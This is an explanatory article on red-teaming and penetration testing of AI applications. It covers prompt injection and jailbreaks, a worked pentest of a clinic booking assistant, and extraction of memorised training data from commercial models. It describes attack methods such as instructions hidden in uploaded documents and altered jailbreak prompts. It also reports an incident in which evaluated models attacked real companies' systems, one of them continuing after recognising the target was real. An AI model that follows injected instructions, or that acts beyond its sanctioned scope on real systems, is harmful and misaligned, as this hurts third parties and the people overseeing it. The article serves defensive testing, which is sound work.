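# Red-teaming and penetration testing of AI models: eliciting sensitive information and comparing human with automated testers

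## What is being tested, and what testers mean by an attack

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it fail, with its owner's permission, to find and fix the failures. Testers, who may be people or programs, mainly check whether the model reveals information it should withhold, such as a customer's address or a password, and whether it produces harmful content, such as instructions for a crime. The target is usually a language model (a program that predicts text) or an application built around one, such as a customer-service chatbot, a search tool for internal documents, or an agent. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by reading email, running code or sending messages.

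### How a prompt becomes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a leak on the next.

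A chatbot's model receives more than the user's question. The application's developer has written a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message and that users usually cannot see. A formatting routine called the chat template joins the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message into a single text. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), a study of attacks on these templates, describes the assembly as deterministic, with fixed markers separating the sections. Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model receives all of this as "one flat token stream", as *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) puts it, and has to infer which parts carry authority.

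Developers train models to give the parts of their input different weight. A system prompt should outrank a user's message, and the model should take facts from a web page but not instructions. But this ranking is only a learned tendency. *LLMON* (2026), a proposal for a markup language for models, notes that a transformer (the network design behind these models) enforces no separation of roles beyond the statistical behaviour it acquired in training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly regards delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not as a hard security boundary.

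*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how much role labels affect the way several models represent text internally. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activations, to recognise which role label surrounded a piece of text. They used the same text under every label, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. On the passages where the model had reasoned before answering, the probes gave the "reasoning" role an average probability of 85% with the original labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's words. In that last case, they gave the "user" role a probability of 2%. The style of the text determined how the model represented it, with hardly any effect from the label.

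That example covers one conversation with one model, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also found that commands hidden in web pages succeeded more often when the probes measured more confusion about roles. This is only a correlation, but a further experiment gives better evidence of a cause. When they rewrote attacks in a neutral style and kept the arguments the same, most of the attacks failed.

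NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database programmer can use a parameterised query, which guarantees that the engine never interprets the user's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token. He concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the problem and should limit what a manipulated model can do. If he is right, one successful attack is not very surprising in itself, and a tester's more useful findings are how much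 effort the attack took and what it gave access to.

### Where sensitive information sits

Some sensitive information sits in the model's weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. A model may assign unusually high probability to a specific sequence because that sequence was in its training data. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call it extraction when someone gets the model to output the sequence. Memorised text is present in every application that uses the model. It is also hard to remove, because a developer cannot delete one person's record from the weights the way they would delete a row from a table. The exact methods that NIST describes involve retraining the model from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint. The weights themselves can also be a target, since a competitor may want to copy the model.

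Attackers may also try to extract the system prompt. Companies may regard these instructions as commercial secrets, because a good one can draw on considerable technical or domain expertise. The system prompt is in the model's context at every turn, so an attacker only needs to get the model to repeat it.

Connected documents and tools hold the information that companies tend to worry about most, such as contracts, email, health records and customer files. This information enters the prompt while the application runs, so it can leak even if it was never in the training data. NIST notes that a user can sometimes obtain database rows verbatim by asking for them, even when the application was only supposed to summarise them. A leak can also happen without an attacker. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an employee who asks a document assistant how refunds work for a particular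 customer. If the access controls are weak, the answer may include that customer's personal details and the staff's internal notes.

Finally, testers look for other users' data. One application often serves many people or companies from a shared search index, and what one person pastes into a chat may remain in logs. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software security non-profit, advises testers to check for leaks by bypassing the model and querying the index directly with different users' credentials. If the index returns a passage the user has no right to see, the system fails the test even if the model does not use it, because the data has already got past the access controls.

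A tester who obtains a secret still has to find out where it came from, because the fix depends on the source. Stricter permissions on a document store won't stop a model from revealing a phone number it memorised in training, and retraining the model won't correct a badly configured index.

### Leaking data and producing harmful content

NIST treats leaking sensitive information and producing harmful content as separate aims of an attacker, which it calls privacy compromise and misuse enablement. The same technique can often serve both, but the failures differ in kind. A leak occurs when particular, true information reaches someone who has no right to it, though the same information would be harmless if shown to its owner. Harmful content need not belong to anyone, and whether it counts as a failure depends on what the developer meant the model to refuse, who the audience is, and how easily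 the user could have found the same material elsewhere.

Leaks have the advantage that testers can check whether they are real. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) prompted a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind with questions about personal details and collected 825 different numbers in the format of a US Social Security number. Only 32 of them occurred in the training data, so a tester who counted every plausible-looking number as a leak would have been wrong about nearly all of them. Of those 32, 31 looked like dummies and one was potentially real.

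### Red-teaming, penetration testing and their origin

The word "red-teaming" comes from the US military. According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), the military used the practice in Cold War simulations in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. Computer security specialists adopted the word for exercises in which a friendly team tries to break into an organisation's network. AI researchers use it even more broadly. *STAR* (2024), which presents a method for testing language models, applies it to any adversarial probing of a system, whether for security holes or for harms to society.

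A penetration test is a narrower kind of red-teaming exercise, with an agreed scope, time limit and report, and is aimed at security failures such as data leaks. NIST's *Penetration testing*, a glossary entry that collects official definitions, describes it as testing in which assessors work under specific constraints and try to defeat a system's security features. According to one of these definitions, most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one. In an AI application, a combination might be a model that follows instructions in an incoming email and an email tool that can send messages to anyone.

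Practitioners use "red-teaming" and "penetration testing" inconsistently. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported from that year's DEF CON hacker conference that "AI red-teaming" had widely become shorthand for testing a model with prompts, while people with a cybersecurity background still took "red-teaming" to mean breaking into networks. The OWASP AI Exchange guide equates penetration testing with conventional security testing in its introduction and sets that aside, but later describes penetration tests for agents that include the model's response to injected instructions. An organisation that orders an "AI pentest" would benefit from clarifying whether it is buying a test of the model, the surrounding software, or both.

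In AI red-teaming, the target is an AI system, and the attacker may be a person, a conventional program or another AI. A different activity with a confusingly similar name uses AI as a tool to attack ordinary computer networks. OWASP's *Red Teaming* page covers this alongside the testing of AI applications. Both activities require permission. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, the documentation of a testing service, tells customers to submit only code or other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test.

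Early testing of language models relied on people who wrote test questions by hand, which was expensive and limited the variety. In February 2022 Perez and colleagues replaced the writers with a second language model. It generated questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged the offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive answers, a rate of 3.7%. In 1,709 of the replies to the same questions, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words of its training data. They presented the method as a complement to manual testing, and found offensive phrases that an earlier set of human-written conversations did not contain. Later that year the AI company Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) with a set of 38,961 attacks for others to study.

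These figures describe models that are long out of date, but current automated testing still uses an attacker, a target and a judge. Researchers disagree about how well this works without people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have devised most new attacks in ordinary computer security, with programs in a supporting role. In research on fooling image classifiers, however, algorithms that needed little computation beat any human. Researchers then applied the algorithmic approach to language models, where, the paper argues, expert humans still routinely outperformed it.

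### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user who writes the input.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the ones it should follow. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, for instance to override the system prompt and make the model print it. It is indirect when the text is in material that the model reads. David C describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the candidate, and the model follows it, even though the applicant has never had access to the system. NIST observes that the victim of an indirect injection is often the legitimate user.

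Authors draw the boundaries between these terms differently. Nasr and colleagues call an attack a jailbreak when the user works against the model's designer and a prompt injection when an outsider works against the user. Direct injection doesn't clearly fit either definition. NIST classes every attack the main user types as a "direct prompting attack" and treats jailbreaks and direct injections as overlapping types within that group. A single message can be both if it overrides the system prompt to obtain forbidden content.

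### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on the attacker's access. Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. With full access to the weights ("white-box"), the attacker can inspect the model's internal states and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. A program can then use the gradients to calculate promising changes instead of guessing. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can have this access, and attacks found on such a model sometimes also work on closed models.

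At the middle level, the attacker sends prompts and receives the output together with the token probabilities. Two wordings of a request may both end in a refusal, but the probabilities can show which came closer to an answer, and the attacker continues from that one. An attacker who sees only the output, as an ordinary chatbot user does, lacks this information. NIST therefore lists withholding the probabilities as a possible defence.

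Access to things other than the model also matters. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page needs control over the page, which NIST calls resource control, and may never send the model a prompt.

### Small failure rates and many attempts

Suppose that an attack on a model succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. That sounds safe, and for one attempt it nearly is. But the attacker can try again. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of failure is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n, so that

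P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.5% and n = 200, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. With about 600 attempts, it reaches 95%. An attacker trying to extract a password needs only one success, and a program that sends one prompt per second makes 200 attempts in less than four minutes.

Real attempts are not fully independent, so the formula's figure can be too high or too low. It can be too high because attempts may resemble one another. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacking model to maximise offensive replies, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It relied heavily on one weakness, so a single repair might have stopped most of those questions. An average can also hide differences between targets. If a model always reveals one of 200 secrets and never reveals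 the other 199, the average success rate is again 0.5%, but 200 attempts on a randomly chosen secret still have only a 0.5% chance of success, far below the formula's 63%. The formula gives too low a figure when a competent attacker learns from each failure, because p rises as the attempts go on.

A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts attempts or whole test situations. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to run each test several times and report how often a failure recurs, and warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it is rare. CSET reports that the organisers of the 2024 DEF CON exercise accepted a flaw only if the participant could show that the input was statistically likely to produce it. This rule keeps out flukes, but it may also keep out a leak that occurs once in two hundred attempts, which a patient attacker would find.

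## How a penetration test of an AI system is carried out

A penetration test of an AI system follows much the same stages as a test of a website or a company network. The testers obtain permission and agree on a scope, work out who might attack, map the system, attack it, reproduce the faults they find, rate their severity and write a report. The owner then repairs the faults and the testers check the repairs.

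The main difference from testing conventional software is that a language model's output varies between runs, so a finding is the rate at which an attack succeeds. Conventional software usually gives the same response to the same input, so a tester who gets in once can show the owner how to do it again. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* (2026), a blog post by the security firm NVISO, argues that test methods built for conventional software fail on AI. Repairs are also less certain. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but a fault in a model's behaviour may require retraining or a limit on the model's tools, and a later model update can bring the fault back.

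Suppose a clinic runs a booking assistant. Its system prompt contains instructions for handling appointments and a rule against discussing other patients. The assistant can search a store of patient documents, such as referral letters and appointment notes, and send email through a tool. Patients use it on the clinic's website, where it should show them only their own documents, while receptionists use it with access to every patient's documents. Anyone can send the clinic a referral letter through a public upload form.

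### Permission, scope and the legal duty to test

The testers start with the owner's aims and a list of everything that connects to the system. They use these to write an agreement that specifies the systems they may attack, the accounts they may use, the dates, the people to call if something breaks and the results that count as failures. The clinic can authorise attacks on its own application, but it probably rents the model and the mail service from other companies, so the testers also need to check those companies' terms.

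It helps to agree on what counts as a failure before testing starts. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to leave out attacks whose success the owner would accept, but to keep them in case the owner's tolerance changes. The clinic may accept a patient getting the assistant to write a silly poem, but not the assistant telling a patient to stop taking a medicine. Security staff can't decide all of this alone. *OWASP Red Teaming*, a guide from Promptfoo, a company that sells testing tools, cites Air Canada as a case where legal and public relations staff would have wanted a say. The airline was held legally responsible for advice its chatbot gave a customer.

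A common mistake is to limit the scope to the chat window. The testers may then report that the assistant refuses every improper request, although nobody has tried sending one through the upload form.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. These requirements have applied since August 2025. Article 55 itself does not specify how many attacks testers must try or what result counts as a pass.

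The clinic is not a provider of such a model, so Article 55 does not require it to test its assistant. The model developer's tests can't cover the clinic's document store. If the clinic is in the EU, Article 32 of the GDPR is more relevant, because it includes regular testing among the appropriate measures for keeping personal data secure.

### The threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, with what access and for what purpose. The testers base it on the agreed scope, past incidents and conversations with the people who run the system. They then turn it into scenarios, each with a target, a goal for the attacker and a rule for what counts as success.

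One attacker might be a patient who wants to read a neighbour's documents and can only type into the clinic's website. Another might be an outsider who has no account but can send in a referral letter. A thief with a stolen database password would not need the assistant. OWASP AI Exchange recommends a separate test for this case because a thief may be able to reconstruct the text of documents from their embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent each passage, and document search often relies on them.

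Published lists of threats help testers consider attackers they could easily overlook, such as those who never type a prompt. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications* ranks the main risks to applications built on large language models (LLMs), like the clinic's. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August 2026, drawing on thousands of real incidents and expert judgement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection ranks first and disclosure of sensitive information second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its work requires, rose from sixth place to third. Invicti, a security company, notes that the former entry on leaked system prompts now covers any hidden context.

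The entries in OWASP's top ten are more useful to the clinic than their order. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 contained enough detail to sort. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the incident counts would look the same if the experts had overestimated the risk. The clinic would do better to set its priorities by what its own assistant can read and send.

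The list also doesn't provide tests, but OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* does, with separate ones for leaks of sensitive data, disclosure of the system prompt and extraction of data from a running system. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model as well as its implementation, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour in operation.

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a catalogue of attacks maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gathering information or removing data, which helps testers describe an attack with several steps. In the clinic example, the outsider has to find the upload form, get a letter into the document store, have the assistant read it and receive the stolen data by email. If the testers list these steps in order, the clinic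 can look for the one that is easiest to block.

NIST's taxonomy, described earlier, defines the attacks, and its newer work adds guidance on defences. SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, covers measures such as access rules and logging. Jannawar (2026), in *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, notes that the catalogue has no baseline for attacks that manipulate a model's tokens. NIST is writing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI, and its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists separate volumes for generative AI and for agents. In May 2026, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that NIST expected a draft on agents in late summer or early autumn and planned to finalise the guidance by 2027. Because of an executive order of September 2026, NIST has renamed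 the series *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. ExecutiveGov describes another NIST draft, on designing automated benchmarks for language models.

### Mapping data sources and tools

Next, the testers map every path by which text reaches the model and every path by which data can leave, using the application's documentation, its configuration and test accounts. In the clinic, text arrives through the chat, the upload form, staff notes and results from the email tool. Data can leave in a reply, an email or a log, or through a link that the user's browser opens. For each path, the testers record who should have access.

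The documentation may describe the system as its developers designed it and omit what has happened since. For example, after the clinic deletes a patient's letter, a copy may remain in the search index or in a cache, a temporary store of recent results. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to check both places. It also recommends forging a document's source, author and date to see whether the application then gives the document more weight. If the assistant gives extra weight to letters from the medical director, an outsider can exploit this by entering the director's name in the author field.

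### Planted records and an isolated copy

The testers then build a copy of the application and, to avoid exposing real patients, fill its document store with records for, say, 300 invented ones. They put unique reference codes in each record, the system prompt and the logs. When a code appears in a reply or an email, the testers know that data has leaked and where it came from.

Planted codes also make leaks easier to count. In one OWASP AI Exchange example, the tester asks for a person's phone number and a program flags any series of digits in the answer. At the clinic, this would flag appointment dates, the clinic's own number and numbers that the model had made up. Searching for planted codes avoids these false alarms, but it misses a leak if the assistant paraphrases a record or spells out the code in words. Testers can catch some of these leaks by giving each fake patient an unusual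 combination of details and reading a sample of the replies. Testers can't use planted records to find out what the model memorised in training, because the model never trained on them.

The copy should not be able to reach real people or systems, because the testers are trying to make the assistant misuse its tools. If they succeed with a live email tool, a real person may receive the message. They can instead connect the tool to a mail server that records messages without delivering them, and block all other outgoing traffic except the connection to the rented model.

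Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what happened when such a barrier was missing. The evaluations measured how well Claude models could break into computers, not whether an application leaked information. Each model had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

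Four of those runs involved a fictional company whose name matched a real website's domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

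The problem occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%, so a few trial runs would probably not have revealed it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed it either. Anthropic names several checks that could have helped, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the runs. It also thinks a prompt that clearly stated the scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Blocking the connection is a stronger measure, though, because it does not depend on how the model interprets its instructions.

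Testers need to watch the traffic as well as restrict it, because a block can fail. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. The clinic's assistant is much less capable of breaking out, but its testers can easily guard against the confusion of names by giving the fake patients email addresses in a domain reserved for testing, which nobody can register.

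### Probing

Before they attack, the testers confirm that the safeguards work in normal use. If an ordinary question is enough to make the assistant show one patient another patient's letter, a successful attack reveals little about how well the safeguard resists attacks. The testers then work through the scenarios and log every input, reply and tool call.

To test the outsider's attack, the testers use the public form to upload a letter containing an instruction. They first check whether the search retrieves the letter when a receptionist asks about the day's bookings, then whether the model follows the instruction. Pasting the letter straight into the prompt would bypass the file conversion and the filters, so it wouldn't show whether the attack could reach the model in practice. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing documents that rank low in the search results, and testing long conversations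 separately from single messages, since a model that refuses in the first turn may comply by the tenth.

The assistant's reply can look normal while its email tool sends data to a stranger, so the testers have to inspect the recorded emails too. If a receptionist must approve each message, the testers test that step too, because a person who has approved fifty harmless emails may not read the next one carefully.

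Probing often goes wrong when testers rely on generic attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a bank's chatbot, where prompts unrelated to banking can produce a misleading success rate. A fixed list of attacks can also give false reassurance. Jannawar assembled 279 prompts that covered six entries of OWASP's 2025 list. Targets that resisted all of them failed within three to five rounds against prompts that a program developed by varying earlier attempts. He built the three test configurations himself, so the result can't show how often this happens in deployed applications, but it makes a clean result from a fixed list less convincing.

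### Reproducing a finding

The testers treat a single success in the log as a finding only after repeating the attack often enough to estimate its success rate. They reset the copy before each run and keep the attack, model version, system prompt and documents the same. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate is specific to a particular session and may not be reproducible. If the testers don't record the configuration, the clinic can't tell later whether its repair or some other change lowered the rate.

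Too few runs can make an application look safer than it is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early 2025 NIST study, tested indirect prompt injection against AI agents. When the researchers repeated the attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers.

Suppose that the clinic's testers got the referral letter to work once and then ran the same attack 200 times. Their finding might look like this:

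| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An instruction in a referral letter causes the assistant to email another patient's details outside the clinic |
| Attacker | An outsider with no account, using the public upload form |
| User during the attack | A receptionist who asks about the day's bookings |
| Rule for a failure | A planted code from another patient's record appears in an email to an outside address |
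| Result | 14 failures in 200 runs (7%; 95% confidence interval 4% to 11%) |
| Comparison | The same letter without the instruction: 0 failures in 200 runs |
| Visible warning | None in 11 of the 14 failures |
| Severity | High |
| Proposed repair | Limit the email tool to a fixed confirmation text and to the address in the patient's file |

The confidence interval gives the range of underlying failure rates that fit the result reasonably well. The comparison is strong evidence that the instruction caused the leaks, since the letter without it produced none. The rate applies only to this letter and this configuration, and a more skilful attacker might write a letter that works more often. The testers keep the text of the attack in a separate file with restricted access.

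### Severity and the report

The testers decide which faults to repair first by combining the failure rate with the harm and the attacker's likely access. For agents, OWASP AI Exchange suggests considering how much the agent does on its own, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can reverse it. The email leak is severe because the clinic can't recall a sent message.

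Testers often make the mistake of ranking findings by success rate alone. A system prompt that patients could extract in 60% of attempts matters less than the 7% leak if it contains only opening hours and booking rules. Testers should also assume that attackers know the technique, as OWASP AI Exchange advises. The likelihood of an indirect injection then depends on whether the attacker can plant the text unnoticed, which the clinic's upload form makes easy. An alarm can justify a lower rating if staff have time to respond, but they are unlikely to stop an email that takes only seconds to send.

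The report lists the findings in order of severity, with the steps and configuration the developers need to reproduce them. It should also list what the testers did not cover, which OWASP AI Exchange treats as a finding in itself. For instance, if the testers ran out of time before testing the search cache and the report omits this, the clinic may conclude that the cache is safe.

### Repair and retest

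The clinic could add a sentence to the system prompt that forbids such emails. This takes little effort but is a weak defense, since the model may not give the system prompt priority. Retraining could make the model less likely to follow instructions in documents, but the clinic rents the model and would have to wait for its developer to retrain it. Even then, retraining might reduce the failure rate without eliminating it.

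A limit on the email tool is more dependable. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP, like David C, recommends restricting what the model can do. At the clinic, a conventional program could send every confirmation to the address in the patient's file. An attacker could still register as a patient and have someone else's details sent to their own address, so the program also needs to fill in a fixed text that contains only the time and place of the appointment. Testers find such gaps by repeating the original attack and also attacking the fix.

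The testers can test this repair without the model, by sending improper requests directly to the email tool and checking that it rejects them. The tool is ordinary software, so the result is again a yes or a no. If the clinic had changed only the system prompt, the testers would have to estimate a failure rate. Suppose they ran the attack another 200 times and saw no failures. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a failure rate of about 1.5% would still produce this result 5% of the time, so the testers couldn't rule out a rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to lower that limit to 0.1%.

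The retest should include ordinary bookings too, because a repair that stops patients from receiving their confirmations has only replaced one fault with another.

A successful retest applies only to the version the testers examined. If the supplier replaces the model, a repair that relied on the old model's behaviour may stop working. Srivastava and colleagues recommend testing again after structural changes to an application, and NIST calls AI security evaluations "a continuously moving target". The clinic can keep the isolated copy, the fake patients and the 200-run test, and repeat the test whenever the model, the system prompt, the document store or the email tool changes.

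## Recovering memorised training data

Planted records can show what an application leaks from its documents, but not what the model memorised in training. To test for memorisation, testers need text from the training data and a way to tell whether the model copied it or only guessed well.

### Why models memorise some sequences

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token in the training text. For most text, the model can do this by learning general patterns. Grammar and common facts, for example, help greatly in predicting the end of a sentence in an encyclopaedia. A phone number follows no such pattern, so its digits become much more probable only if the weights encode that particular number. A single adjustment usually changes the weights too little to do this, but training makes another adjustment for each further copy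 of the text.

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured how repetition affects memorisation in seven older open models, all trained on a text collection that included emails from the energy company Enron. They generated 315,000 texts and searched them for email addresses from the training data. The models produced 3 (0.2%) of the 1,806 addresses that occurred only once in that data and 1,191 (26.9%) of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The rate stayed below 1% up to 13 occurrences and then rose steeply. An address in an email signature can easily occur that often, because every reply copies it.

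Larger models also memorise more. Four of the seven models belong to the Pythia family and differ only in size. When the researchers prompted them with a blank email header, the smallest, with 70 million weights, produced an average of 1 real address in 5,000 outputs. The largest, with 1.4 billion, produced 263. The largest model also wrote far more address-like strings, but a higher share of them were real: 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for the smallest.

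How often a string is repeated in the training data affects both how likely it is to leak and how serious the leak would be. A string is "k-eidetic memorised" if an attacker can extract it and it occurs in at most k training examples. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) notes that a low k is more worrying, since a name and phone number from a few documents are more private than a common word. Text that is repeated many times is easier to extract, but anyone could often find it elsewhere.

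### The standard test

In the standard test, the tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data, prompts the model with the first 50 tokens, and checks whether it outputs the remaining 50 verbatim.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) defends 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's minimum match length, because a shorter match may be a common phrase or something the prompt gave away. Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), in which Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues report that models with some extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. They generated 100 texts for every excerpt of a few hundred words and counted a word as recovered if it fell within any five-word match. This produces about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so everyday phrases can cover many pages by chance.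 *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also reports unbroken copied passages of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as real extraction. Cooper has co-written several papers that use the 50-token standard, so this is an insider's view, but the objection to five-word matches is sound.

An exact match on a single run is a crude measure, because the output varies between runs. The generation probability is more precise. It is the probability that the model produces the whole sequence after a given prompt, which is the product of the token probabilities:

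P(sequence | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prompt, tokens 1 to 49)

A tester who can see the token probabilities can use a program to feed the known text to the model and read the probability of each correct next token, without waiting for the model to generate the sequence.

A 50-token sequence can be improbable even when each of its tokens is likely. If every token has a probability of 0.87, the sequence has a probability of about 1/1,000. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in about 3,000. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a safer assumption here than for a series of different attacks because the prompt stays the same and only the random choice of tokens varies.

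Many tests avoid randomness by using greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. Greedy decoding would reproduce the example sequence on the first attempt, since a token with a probability of 0.87 is always the most probable one. But if even one token of a memorised sequence ranks second, greedy decoding will never produce the sequence, though random sampling may produce it often.

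### From GPT-2 to whole books

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues showed that extraction was a practical attack. They could only send prompts to OpenAI's GPT-2 and read its output. According to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), they still recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses verbatim.

Chatbots are harder to test in this way. Their developers train them to answer a message instead of continuing it, so a chatbot that receives half a news article may comment on it without supplying the other half. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got around this by asking ChatGPT 3.5 to repeat a single word endlessly. Some of the replies contained training text unrelated to the prompt. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers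 counted an output as memorised only if at least 50 tokens of it exactly matched text in a collection that the model had probably trained on. The longest string they extracted was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

Ahmed and colleagues recovered far longer texts from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They chose 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, and gave each model the first few words of a book with an instruction to continue it exactly. If the reply roughly matched the next words, they repeatedly asked the model to go on, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak in which a program sends randomly altered versions of the instruction until one works.

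To avoid counting coincidences, they included only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book in order and almost word for word. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
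| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

Each row of the table describes a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table should not be read as a ranking. This book is also an extreme case. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none of the models reproduced text beyond its opening.

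For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the book's characters and plot, but none of the text met the matching rule, so the recovered share was zero. Without the rule, someone judging by general resemblance might have counted this output as a leak.

These models are now more than a year old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application by the end of November 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models. But the method still worked on some of the four systems when the researchers checked again on 9 December 2025, three months after they had warned the companies.

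### Personal data

A famous novel is a nearly ideal target for extraction. Many copies and quotations circulate, its opening is publicly available to use as a prompt, and it is long enough to rule out a coincidental match. A private person's phone number, by contrast, may appear on a single web page and has only about ten digits. The book experiments show that commercial models can store long texts in their weights and that safeguards did not reliably prevent their extraction, but they don't show that the same models would output a phone number that appeared once in their training data.

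Recent studies of personal data don't settle this either, because they tested much smaller models, with at most 13 billion weights. Makhlouf and colleagues found that about 0.2% of addresses seen once in training leaked, which suggests that rare data seldom leaks. But the largest commercial models may well memorise more, and even a low rate can affect many people. At that rate, about 1,700 in a million such addresses would leak.

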